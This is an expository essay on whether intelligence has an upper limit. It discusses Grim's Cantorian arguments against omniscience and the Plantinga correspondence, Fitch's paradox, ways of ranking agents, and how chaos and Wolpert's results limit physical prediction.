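# Is There a Ceiling on Intelligence? Omniscience, Unlimited Problem-Solving and Unbounded Learning

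## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

A ceiling on intelligence is a level of intelligence that no agent can exceed. An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a computer program or perhaps a whole research institute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and much of the formal work starts from a similar definition. Whether this capacity has a limit is a question for logicians, epistemologists and learning theorists at least as much as for engineers. Their answers differ, partly because they mean different things by a ceiling.

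The question often comes up in discussions of machines that improve themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every human intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and could therefore build a better one. His description sets no end to the series. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks the process might stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, though people who discuss it sometimes tacitly assume it would reach them, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. A hardware design or a family of algorithms can reach a point where it can't be improved further, a supply of data can run out, and a civilisation with one star has fewer resources for computing than one with the galaxy's 200 billion. These are ceilings for particular kinds of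 agent. It is harder to say whether anything would still limit an agent whose hardware, algorithms and data were all as good as they could be.

One can believe that intelligence has a ceiling without having a view on how high it is. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) allows that intelligence may have limits, much as primate brain size seems to cap human social groups at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. On this argument, the limit could be close to human intelligence or far above it.

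### Three candidates

The most literal candidate for a ceiling is omniscience, which means knowing every truth and believing no falsehood. Laplace famously imagined a similar intelligence that works out the whole future from the present state of every particle. Omniscience is a state, defined by what an agent knows at a given time, not by how the agent gained that knowledge or uses it. If that state is possible, it seems to be an obvious ceiling, since no truth remains to add.

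A second candidate is solving everything, which means being able to give the right answer to every instance of every well-defined problem. This ability differs from knowledge, and an agent can have either without the other. A child who has mastered long division can divide 7,406 by 23 without already knowing that the answer is 322. Conversely, Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that automated theorem provers can already produce one true statement after another, with no sense of priority and no use for the results, and that this is not very intelligent behaviour. The meaning of "everything" also depends on which problems count. A wide class would include problems such as the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop. If the class is narrow, according to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), the claim's meaning comes entirely from the restriction, and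 "universal problem solver" becomes a new name for competence within a chosen domain.

The third candidate is learning as well as anything can. Learning capacity is an ability to gain abilities, and it has at least three aspects that are easy to confuse: the range of things an agent can come to know or do, how efficiently it learns them, and how much it can accumulate in total. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is the usual reference for putting efficiency first. Ord reads him as prioritizing capability per unit of input, where the input may be data, computation or built-in knowledge. In a later post, Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. After a while the ball is very nearly a sphere, and further work hardly shows. The blogger Towell quotes this post in order to dispute it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.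 A ceiling on efficiency would not by itself limit how much an agent can learn in total, since a learner could use all the information in every observation and still always have more to learn.

A small theorem in Alexander (2019), *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, shows why ability and learning need separate treatment. It concerns deterministic agents that act step by step in deterministic environments and collect numerical rewards. However clever an agent is, a second agent can earn exactly the same total reward in any one environment by replaying the first agent's moves in order and ignoring everything it observes. No single environment can therefore serve as a test of intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction for present systems. They argue that the fair counterpart of an ideal learning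 algorithm is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure, not the trained model.

Intelligence could therefore have a ceiling in one of these senses but not in another. Ord holds that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because it would have to run experiments to find things out and could still lose a game whose rules put it at a disadvantage.

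### Reached, approached or absent

Hutter uses board games to illustrate two kinds of ceiling. In a world that contains only noughts and crosses, intelligence has a maximum that agents easily reach, since programs can learn optimal strategies by playing against themselves. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That search is out of reach in practice, so real players get closer and closer to a level they do not reach. Hutter adds that the universe might just hold enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. Chess therefore has a maximum if every theoretical strategy counts, but it may have only a bound if we consider only players that someone could build.

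A third possibility is easy to mistake for the second. Suppose an agent's intelligence after t years is either 1 − 1/t or the natural logarithm, log t.

| t | 1 − 1/t | log t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 13.82 |

Both agents keep improving forever, but more and more slowly. The first never reaches 1, though it eventually passes every level below 1. Mathematicians call 1 the supremum of the agent's levels, meaning the lowest value that none of them exceeds. *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses a supremum to define the ceiling on an agent whose development is stuck in one region of possibilities. The second agent has no upper bound. It passes any level M once t exceeds e to the power M, which may take an extremely long time. If t counted seconds since the Big Bang, log t would now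 be about 41.

Slowing progress is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling. Ord makes this point for improvements that come in discrete rounds. If the nth round adds 1/n, the total grows without limit, even though the contributions shrink towards zero. If the nth round instead adds 1/n^1.01, the total never exceeds about 100.6. After a thousand rounds, the two totals are roughly 7.49 and 7.25. Someone who saw only those records, and didn't know the rules behind them, couldn't tell which process had a ceiling.

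Rescaling a measure of intelligence can remove its upper bound. Hutter takes a score I that is bounded at 1 and replaces it with 1/(1 − I). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, so an agent whose score was approaching a bound now has a score that grows towards infinity, even though its behaviour is the same. Hutter does not think much of the new scale, since the old one correctly shows a gain of a thousandth as a slight improvement. Ord gives an example where both scales are reasonable. Engineers measure a system by the percentage of tasks it gets right or by the average time between its failures, and when the first figure reaches 100 per cent, the second becomes infinite. No such rescaling changes how agents rank against each other, so whether there is an agent at the very top depends only on the ranking. Distinguishing an approached bound from endless slow growth also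 requires a trustworthy scale.

### Agents without a single ranking

Calling one agent the most intelligent assumes that agents can be ranked. Suppose agent P scores 9 at chess and 3 at finding its way around a city, agent Q scores 4 and 7, and agent R scores 2 and 2. P and Q each beat R at both tasks, but neither beats the other at both, so the agents are only partly ordered. If these are the only agents, P and Q are both what mathematicians call maximal elements, meaning that no other agent surpasses them. There is no greatest element, which would have to surpass all the others. Each task has a best score that some agent reaches, but no agent reaches both.

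Averaging the scores does not settle the ranking, because the result depends on the weights. With equal weights P gets 6 and Q gets 5.5, but if navigation counts twice as much as chess, P drops to 5 and Q rises to 6. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any choice of weights is arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no privileged way to sort them into types. If a system's intelligence is 3.56 on one model, they write, it will be very different on some equally plausible model. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move. It seems fair to call both narrower than a person, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, but that does not give us a scale on which every possible agent can be placed.

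Alexander instead treats environments as voters. For any two agents A and B, each environment ranks three verdicts (A is more intelligent, B is, or they are equal) according to the rewards it gave them. By Kenneth Arrow's theorem on elections, if there are finitely many voters, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and settles each pair of options only by how voters rank that pair must make one voter a dictator. A single environment would then decide which agent is more intelligent, and the example of the replaying agent showed what is wrong with that. With infinitely many voters, there are rules without a dictator. These rely on free ultrafilters, which mathematicians can prove exist but, in a precise sense, cannot give a concrete example of. This doesn't help much with ranking actual agents, but it does show that consistent rankings without a dictator exist and that there are many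 to choose from.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about weights. They adopt a measure that averages an agent's performance across an enormous class of environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and they think this preference for simplicity follows from first principles. Judging that claim requires an exact definition of simplicity, which in turn requires an exact definition of a procedure.

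### Programs, complexity and the diagonal argument

A procedure is computable if a computer program could carry it out given enough time and memory. Searching chess to the end is computable by this definition, although no machine will finish the search. Whether a procedure is computable does not depend on the choice of computer, because any general-purpose machine can simulate any other by running a suitable interpreter. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length.

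The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, since a couple of lines of code will print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that will reproduce it. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of the interpreter, which is negligible for long strings but can matter a lot for short ones.

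No program can compute this quantity for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra lines, it would go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the enlarged program would still be far shorter than a million bits, and no program that short can print that string, so the original program cannot exist. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this uncomputability as one reason for comparing agents by votes.

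The last tool, the diagonal argument, goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are too large to list. Here are the first four digits of four binary sequences, with the diagonal in bold.

| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
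| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0101, and flipping each one gives 1010. This new sequence differs from the first row in its first digit, from the second row in its second digit, and so on, so it is not in the table. Any table of four rows must leave out some sequences, since there are sixteen possible strings of four digits. But the same method also works on an infinite list of infinite sequences. Adding the new sequence to the list doesn't make the list complete, because repeating the method produces another sequence that is missing.

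The argument also applies to computable sequences. If a program can print any digit of any sequence in the list, a slightly longer one can print the flipped diagonal, so no computable list of computable sequences contains them all. A program can list all programs, but many of those stall and never produce a full sequence. Now suppose each row is an agent and the digits are its answers to a numbered series of yes-or-no questions. The flipped diagonal is then a set of answers that no agent in the list gives in full. It matters whether those could be the right answers to real questions, and that has to be settled case by case.

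Could even an ideal agent know every truth, and how much of the physical future could it predict? Is there a solver for every well-defined problem, or a learner that no other learner beats? Learning might go on forever, but if an agent could run out of things to learn, it might no longer count as intelligent. If we insist on measuring intelligence on a single scale, does that scale have a top? If it doesn't, what would "superintelligence" mean?

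## Whether anyone could know every truth

An omniscient being must know every truth and believe no falsehoods. The second requirement rules out an odd case that Grim describes in *On Omniscience and a 'Set of All Truths'*, in which a being knows every truth but also believes some falsehoods, contradicting what it knows. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor’s Theorem*, defines omniscience one proposition at a time. If a proposition is true, the being knows it, and if it is false, the being does not believe it. A proposition is what a sentence claims, so "snow is white" and "la neige est blanche" express the same one. Most of this literature concerns God, whom classical theists take to be omniscient, but its arguments apply to any knower.

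Knowing every truth differs from knowing as much as possible. If a single truth were unknowable, nobody could be omniscient, but an agent that knew all the others would still have reached a maximum. If for every possible state of knowledge there were a better one, there would be no maximum. If two agents each knew something the other could not know, both might have reached a maximum with neither ranking above the other, like the chess player and the navigator who each excelled at one task. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord once proposed to call a being omniscient if it knows whatever a being of its sort can know. Grim replied that tomato juice, which can't know anything, would then be omniscient. A useful definition of maximal knowledge therefore has to compare agents of different kinds.

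### Grim's Cantorian argument

The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued since 1984 that there is no set of all truths, and hence no omniscient being. A set is a collection that counts as one object, and a subset is any selection of its members, including all or none of them. Lampert and Waldrop state the argument's assumptions separately in *Grim Variations*. The argument also uses Cantor's theorem as a premise, and runs as follows.

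1. There is a set T whose members are all the truths and nothing else.
2. For every subset of T, there is a truth about that subset.
3. The truths that go with different subsets are themselves different.
4. Every set has more subsets than members.

By premises 2 and 3, there are at least as many truths as T has subsets. By premise 4, that is more truths than T has members. So T leaves some truths out, which contradicts premise 1. Grim concludes that T does not exist.

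For example, if T contained only two truths, that snow is white and that seven is prime, it would have four subsets. For each subset, there would be a truth about whether it contains the truth about snow.

| Subset of T | A truth about that subset |
|---|---|
| no members | It does not contain the truth about snow |
| the truth about snow | It contains the truth about snow |
| the truth about seven | It does not contain the truth about snow |
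| both truths | It contains the truth about snow |

The right-hand column holds four different truths, since "it" refers to a different subset in each row. None of them was in T. Adding them gives T six members and 64 subsets, which makes the shortage worse.

Two infinite sets are the same size if their members can be matched one to one. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because doubling matches each whole number with an even one. Cantor proved that no such matching exists between the members of a set and its subsets. Suppose every truth in T had a subset of T as its partner, with no subset left over. Let D be the set of truths that do not belong to their partners. D would then be the partner of some truth d. If d is in D, it belongs to its partner, so it can't be in D. If d is not in D, it doesn't belong to its partner, so it must be in D. Both cases are contradictory,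 so D has no partner. This is the flipped diagonal again. Each truth has a row, with a one for each member of T that its partner contains and a zero for each that it lacks.

John Abbruzzese, who defends omniscience, suggested that this argument does not apply to the truths because there are infinitely many of them. Grim (2000) answers in *The Being That Knew Too Much* that Cantor's theorem holds for infinite sets of every size.

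Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, suggested that there is no omniscient being, because what such a being knew would make up a set of all truths, and there is no such set. Grim did not present this as a proof and confined it to "any logic we have". In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim is bolder and calls the logical case "as close to a knock-down argument as one ever gets".

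A different theory of sets might save premise 1. Bringsjord suggested giving up the axiom that gathers all the subsets of a set into a further set. Grim replied that another axiom, separation, still causes trouble. Separation lets any condition pick out a subset, so T would have a subset containing just the truths about sets of truths. By the diagonal method, that subset would have more members than T. Lembke points out that some rival set theories aim to allow a set of everything. The usual system avoids paradox with axioms that some logicians consider ad hoc, and its usefulness in mathematics doesn't prove that a universal set is impossible. In one rival, W. V. Quine's New Foundations, Cantor's theorem fails because some conditions do not determine a set. Grim objects that applying this to truths would mean accepting that there are things about which there is no truth at all.

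### The exchange with Plantinga

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, was inclined to agree with Grim that there is no set of all truths, but he asked why omniscience should require one. *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) contains the correspondence that followed. Plantinga argued that we can talk about all the things of some kind without supposing that they form a set. "Every proposition is true or not true" seems to be about all propositions, and it seems true whatever set theorists decide. Similarly, a being might know every true proposition even if those propositions don't form a set. Lembke adds Richard Cartwright's comparison with the cookies in a jar. To speak of them, we need only the cookies, not a further object that has them as members.

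Grim gave two answers. He wrote that logicians' only formal account of what "all" means uses sets, and he also rebuilt the argument without sets. Take any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and nothing else, and call the things that have it t's. Now take the properties that apply to at least one t, along with one property that applies to nothing. Suppose some relation gives each t one of these properties as its partner, with no property left over. A t may lack the property that is its partner. For example, the truth that seven is prime would lack its partner if that partner were the property of being about snow. Let D be the property of being a t that lacks its partner. A t whose partner was D would have D if and only if it lacked D, so no t can have D as its partner. There are therefore more of these properties than t's. But for each property there is a different truth, such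 as the truth that it is a property, so the t's can't be all the truths.

Plantinga objected at first that matchings and comparisons of size belong to set theory. When Grim defined both in terms of properties and relations, Plantinga accepted the definitions and instead rejected the premise that supplies D. In general form, the premise says that however we pair the things that have some property with properties, there is a further property that belongs to exactly those things that lack the property they are paired with. Some properties, such as not being a married bachelor, belong to everything, so the premise covers properties too. If we pair each property with itself, the premise yields the property of not applying to oneself. That property applies to itself exactly when it doesn't, which is a version of Russell's paradox. Plantinga was much surer that every proposition is true or not true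 than that D always exists, so he gave up D.

Grim replied that even if D, "being a t that lacks its partner", is not a property, it is still a condition or specification. There are more such conditions than t's, and there is a truth about each, so the same argument applies to conditions. Grim also objected that Plantinga had no rule for deciding which diagonal constructions to reject. Rejecting them all would mean giving up a good deal of mathematics, including Cantor's results about infinite sizes, and Grim doubted that any rule could separate the good constructions from the bad. Plantinga answered that when several claims jointly lead to a contradiction, his principle was to give up the one with the least intuitive support. He added that philosophers seldom have anything more mechanical to go on.

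Plantinga then asked what Grim's conclusion was supposed to be. It seems to be that no proposition is about all propositions, but that is itself a proposition about all propositions. Grim considered saying only that the concept of such a proposition is incoherent, like the concept of a round square, but he preferred to draw no conclusion of his own and only lead his opponent into contradiction. Plantinga developed the objection into a short proof that no Cantorian argument against propositions about all propositions is sound. Any such argument needs at least one of these propositions as a premise. If the argument were sound, that premise would not exist, and a premise that does not exist can't be true.

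Grim admired this proof, and fell back on particular cases. If someone presented a being that supposedly knew everything, he could apply the argument to what that being knew and show that something was missing. Plantinga answered that the premises of a particular argument still depend on talk of all propositions, for instance when they mention a relation that applies to every proposition. In his last letter he conceded that if omniscience means the greatest possible degree of knowledge, Grim's reasoning might imply that there is no greatest degree. But he still saw no real difficulty in the claim that God knows each proposition if and only if it is true. They ended the correspondence without agreeing.

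Grim later called the particular version a "logic bomb". He argued that anyone who defends omniscience already believes in propositions about all propositions, and so can hardly object when the premises include some. This seems right, but the argument shows only that the defender's beliefs are inconsistent with the existence of D. It doesn't determine which to give up, and Plantinga had already rejected D.

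### Self-refutation, a miscount and open-ended truths

Lembke finds Plantinga's charge of self-refutation decisive and applies it to sets. "No set contains all truths" is a statement about all sets, and in standard set theory there is no set of all sets. If a statement about all things of a kind requires a set of those things, Grim's conclusion has no truth value. The same would be true of "nothing exists" and "there is no object with six legs", though both are plainly false. Lembke also thinks the case-by-case version would work equally well against the obvious truth that all existing things exist.

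The charge depends on the assumption that we can talk about all sets only if there is a set of all sets. Without that assumption, "no set contains all truths" can be true, just as "no set contains all sets" can. But then nothing follows about omniscience, because a being could know all the truths even if no set contains them. The set version of Grim's argument therefore needs an assumption that undermines its own conclusion. The version with properties doesn't need this assumption, and the dispute over that version is still about D.

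Grim's own position has shifted. Lembke quotes a 2008 paper in which Grim and Nicholas Rescher deny that Cantor's theorem is enough to show that a totality of all truths is impossible. They propose collections called plena. Unlike a set, a plenum has enough members to assign a different one to each of its sub-collections. According to Grim, a logic with room for plena would have to give up the law that every proposition is true or false, or the law that none is both, or perhaps both laws in their full generality. He thinks giving up omniscience would be less destructive.

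Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, attacks premise 3 instead. On one well-known theory, a proposition is a function that assigns true or false to each possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds then express the same proposition. Facts about which members a set has are necessary, so they hold in every world. On this theory, the four truths in the table above are therefore all the same truth, which is also the truth that seven is prime. Grim had tried to avoid this result by joining each membership fact to a contingent truth, such as that snow is white. But the combination is true in exactly the worlds where snow is white, so it adds no new truth.

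Omniscience is less far-fetched on this theory. If there were only three possible worlds, there would be eight propositions, four of them true in any given world, and an agent who knew which world was actual could deduce all four. However, the theory also treats all mathematical truths as a single proposition, so anyone who knows that one and one make two knows every theorem. Beall acknowledges that many philosophers reject the theory for such reasons, though he thinks it is defensible. The theory fits poorly with the study of intelligence because it implies that a great mathematician knows no more mathematics than a child who can count.

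One can also keep the truths distinct but deny that they all exist at once. A concept is indefinitely extensible if any definite collection of things that fall under it lets us specify another thing that falls under it. Truth seems to be such a concept, since any set of truths yields a new truth about one of its subsets. In *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, Luna Cabañero (2012) argues that Grim's set-theoretic reasoning depends on mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us, and could fail on an account that uses indefinite extensibility. Luna Cabañero also suggests that one can define an omniscient being without generalising over any inconsistent multiplicity.

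Omniscience might be defined in an open-ended way, so that a being is omniscient if it knows any truth that someone specifies. Somewhat similarly, the fifth-century Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa took the Buddha's omniscience to be a capacity to know whatever he turned his mind to, rather than knowledge of everything at once. A being with that capacity might never have a complete collection of truths, but it could know any truth that someone named.

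### Truths that only one subject can know

Grim's other main argument concerns indexicals, which are words such as "I", "now" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Grim uses an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, and then realises that the sack is in his own cart.

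In his story about himself, Grim learns "I am making a mess". He might already have known that Patrick Grim was making a mess, if amnesia had made him forget who he was. He might also have seen a clumsy man in the shop's mirror and known that "he" was making a mess, without recognising himself. Neither would explain why he stops and tidies up, so knowing that he himself is making a mess is knowing something more. Other people can know what Patrick Grim is doing, but it seems that nobody else can know what Grim knows when he thinks "I am making a mess". Grim is not omniscient, and any other being lacks this knowledge, so no being is omniscient.

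The argument also applies to time. Knowing that a meeting starts at noon doesn't explain why someone hurries to collect their papers, unless they also know that it is noon now. If the fact that it is noon now is a further truth, a timeless being can't know it.

On Perry's own account, the shopper enters a new belief state, but other people can believe what he believes in that state. Steven Boër and William Lycan say that the content is the same and attribute the difference to pragmatics, meaning how speakers use the words. An omniscient being could then still know the very thing that Grim knows, although not in the same state or in the same words. Grim finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that the shopper learns something. The shopper is also ashamed of what he has just learned, namely that he is the one making the mess.

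In a 1979 paper, David Lewis imagined two gods who each know every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is. If knowing who one is does not count as knowing a further proposition, both gods are omniscient, but they lack something they need to act sensibly. If it does count, each god could learn a truth that the other could not, so neither could know every truth. Perry's account therefore allows for omniscience but makes it somewhat less valuable, because an agent could know every truth and still not know that the torn sack was its own.

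Lampert and Waldrop show that the Cantorian argument still applies if we excuse an agent from knowing other people's first-person truths. They consider only trivial truths of self-identity, such as that two equals two. For any set of these truths, there is a corresponding truth of the same kind, that the set is identical to itself, and different sets give different truths. By the diagonal argument, no set contains even all the truths of self-identity. Requiring only the truths that a being is able to know doesn't help, since a perfect knower can presumably know trivialities.

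Lampert and Waldrop make a parallel point about an argument against omniscience that Grim bases on the Liar paradox. Take the sentence "X does not believe that this sentence is true". If it is true, X misses a truth, and if it is false, X believes a falsehood. Their variation, based on the related Curry's paradox, applies even to reasoners who are far from omniscient. Take "if X believes this sentence, then 0 = 1", and suppose that X believes only truths. If X believes the sentence, it is true, and then 0 = 1. That is what the sentence claims, so we have proved it. If X also believes everything provable, X believes the sentence, and so 0 = 1. Lampert and Waldrop conclude that the idea of a perfect logical reasoner is already paradoxical, however little else the reasoner knows. However, the proof assumes that X can use its own infallibility as a premise, and a more modest reasoner might not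 do so.

Philosophers often respond to such sentences by dividing truth into levels, so that no sentence can apply a notion of truth to its own level. Grim accepts that this removes the Liar-style contradiction. But he argues that such theories have no notion of truth that covers every level, and that an omniscient being would have to know truths at every level.

### Fitch's paradox

An agent that isn't omniscient might hope to become omniscient by learning one truth after another. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof relevant to this hope. It uses two facts about knowledge: only truths can be known, and anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. Let A be an agent and p any proposition.

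1. Suppose A knows the following: p is true, and A does not know that p.
2. Then A knows the first part, that p.
3. A also knows the second part, that A does not know that p.
4. Since only truths can be known, it follows from step 3 that A does not know that p.
5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so what we supposed in step 1 is impossible.
6. Now suppose that A could know any truth whatever, and that there is some truth p that A does not in fact know.
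7. Then it is true that p and that A does not know that p. By step 6, A could know this, but by step 5, A could not.
8. So if A could know every truth, there is no truth that A does not already know.

The proof also works if "A knows" is replaced with "someone at some time knows". This version is a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable in principle, since few of them want to say that every truth is actually known. Some have turned to intuitionistic logic, where one can prove that there is no unknown truth, but it doesn't follow that every truth is known. A more common response is to restrict the principle that all truths are knowable to exclude truths like the one in step 7.

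For a single agent, the result is easier to accept. Suppose that on Monday a library has an even number of books and A hasn't counted them. Then the number is even and A doesn't know it. A librarian can know both facts together, but A can't, because once A learns that the number is even, it is no longer true that A doesn't know it. A can learn later that the number was even on Monday and that A didn't know it then, because a truth about a particular date doesn't change. Before counting, A can also know that the number is either odd or even and that A doesn't know which.

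If an agent doesn't know some ordinary truth, then there is a second truth, that the first is true and the agent doesn't know it. The agent can't learn this second truth while it remains true. This doesn't prevent anyone from becoming omniscient, because the second claim stops being true once the agent learns the first, and there are no such truths about an agent with no gaps in its knowledge.

### Which conclusion each argument supports

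The Cantorian argument shows that there is no set of all truths, if truths are as distinct from one another as most philosophers think and the usual principles about sets hold. That rules out omniscience for any agent whose knowledge forms a set, which presumably includes every person, animal and computer program. The result is hardly surprising for agents with finite memories, which couldn't store infinitely many separate truths anyway.

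A cleverer agent would not necessarily know what these agents miss, either. A language with a finite alphabet has only as many finite sentences as there are whole numbers, and an infinite set has more subsets than that. Most of the extra truths therefore concern subsets that no sentence of the language can single out. Grim noted a similar shortage in formal systems. If a system can treat each of its own predicates as an object, its objects have more properties than it has predicates to express. He also used Gödel's theorems to argue that ideal reasoners of a certain kind would miss some truths of arithmetic.

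Grim's argument supports only a limit on how we may speak of "all truths" when it is applied to a being whose knowledge does not form a set, such as Plantinga's God. We must then either give up speaking of all truths, which makes it hard to say what Grim is denying, or deny that some diagonal properties exist, though they seem to. Plantinga's choice of the second option is reasonable, since Grim can hardly state his premises without generalising about propositions.

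The argument from indexicals concludes more directly that there is no omniscient being, without a premise about a totality of truths. It assumes that first-person thoughts express truths of their own and that more than one subject has such thoughts. Even then, an agent that knew everything except what others know through their first-person thoughts might have reached a maximum. Fitch's paradox shows only that an agent can never know both that a particular claim is true and that the agent does not know it, which does not count against an omniscient being or a totality of truths.

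## How far the physical world can be predicted

An agent could know none of the truths in these arguments and still predict what every planet, storm and voter will do. In 1814 Laplace described an intelligence that would predict all this from the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant, and would know the past just as well. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) treat this picture as a reason people expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to excel at everything. Laplace thought astronomy gave us a feeble idea of such an intelligence, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

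Laplace's intelligence must know the exact laws of nature, and those laws must allow only one future. It also needs exact data about the present, and enough memory and speed to do the calculation, though physics limits both memory and speed. Finally, it must be outside the system it predicts, because otherwise it would have to predict its own predictions. Philosophers and physicists still argue about whether the laws allow only one future. Even if they do, and even if computation is unlimited, the need for exact data and the need to be outside the system still pose problems.

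### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors about its present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀, then after a time t it is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast two nearly identical states move apart. The formula holds only while the error is small. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, it is useful for a time

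T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If the initial data are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the error reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. If the data are a thousand times more precise, the error takes about ten more doublings to reach the limit, since 2 to the power 10 is 1,024, so the forecast stays useful for about twenty more days.

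| Error in the data | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 50 days |

A forecast for a whole year would need data about 10^53 times as precise as those in the first row. Heninger and Johnson write that the length of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the data.

A logarithm has no upper bound, so prediction has a ceiling only if something stops the initial error from shrinking. Heninger and Johnson list several sources of error, including imprecise instruments, rounding in the calculation and outside forces that the model leaves out. A cleverer forecaster could reduce some of these. But heat makes molecules move randomly, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can quickly magnify that uncertainty to everyday scale.

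In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a stronger argument that applies to fluids such as the atmosphere, which move on many scales at once. An error about a small eddy soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large, then for eddies twice as large again. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so the early steps take much less time than the later ones. In a standard model of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies the time a step takes by about 0.63.

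Suppose the last step, to the largest weather patterns, takes 5 days. The step before it takes about 0.63 times as long, or 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. If we observe eddies down to half the largest size, we can forecast 5 days ahead. Observing them down to a quarter of the largest size gives 8.1 days, and the next two halvings give 10.1 and 11.4. With ever finer data, the forecast range would approach 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, but never reach it. Lorenz's estimate for the largest patterns was between two and three weeks.

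Lorenz worked with a simplified model, and nobody has proved the result for the full equations of fluid motion. If small eddies were no faster than large ones, each halving would add the same number of days and there would be no bound. In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow in the ordinary exponential way, so more precise data would still extend the forecast, but only by seconds, which leaves the horizon finite for practical purposes.

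### Tasks with low ceilings

Headroom is the gap between human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent would do it badly. They say that tasks of the second kind have a "low ceiling", and their main example is predicting chaotic systems. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but they write that after about ten days it is better to guess from the historical climate of the place.

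That guess still has some value. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but the records show how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson accept that one can reliably predict the statistics of the motion in fairly simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might do this better than we can. In harder cases, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Some patterns may still hold even then, such as the way energy is spread across the scales of a turbulent fluid, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But it couldn't recover all the detail that the chaos has made unpredictable.

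Heninger and Johnson apply the idea to people, too. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If this makes some of what people do unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate anyone precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson think this is likely, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether uncertainty about atoms ever grows into uncertainty about behaviour.

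An agent can sometimes control what it cannot predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting draughts, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Similarly, someone who wants to win an argument can wait for the reply and respond to it. An agent that can forecast only two weeks ahead can still pursue a goal for fifty years if it keeps observing and has the means to correct its course. Chaos therefore limits some abilities that intelligence would otherwise improve, but it is much harder to say how far this limits what an intelligent agent can achieve.

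### Predictors inside the universe

Chaos would not limit an intelligence with perfect data, but David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, has shown that such an intelligence would still fail at some predictions if it were part of the universe it was predicting. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time, and defines a device as a pair of functions on U.

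- The setup function X describes how the device is configured in each history, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

A physical variable, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon, is also a function Γ on U, with at least two possible values. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x that occurs in some history and guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to γ?". In every history where X = x, the answer Y must be 1 if Γ = γ and −1 if not. To infer the sky at noon, a device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "will it be cloudy?" and another that does the same for "will it be clear?".

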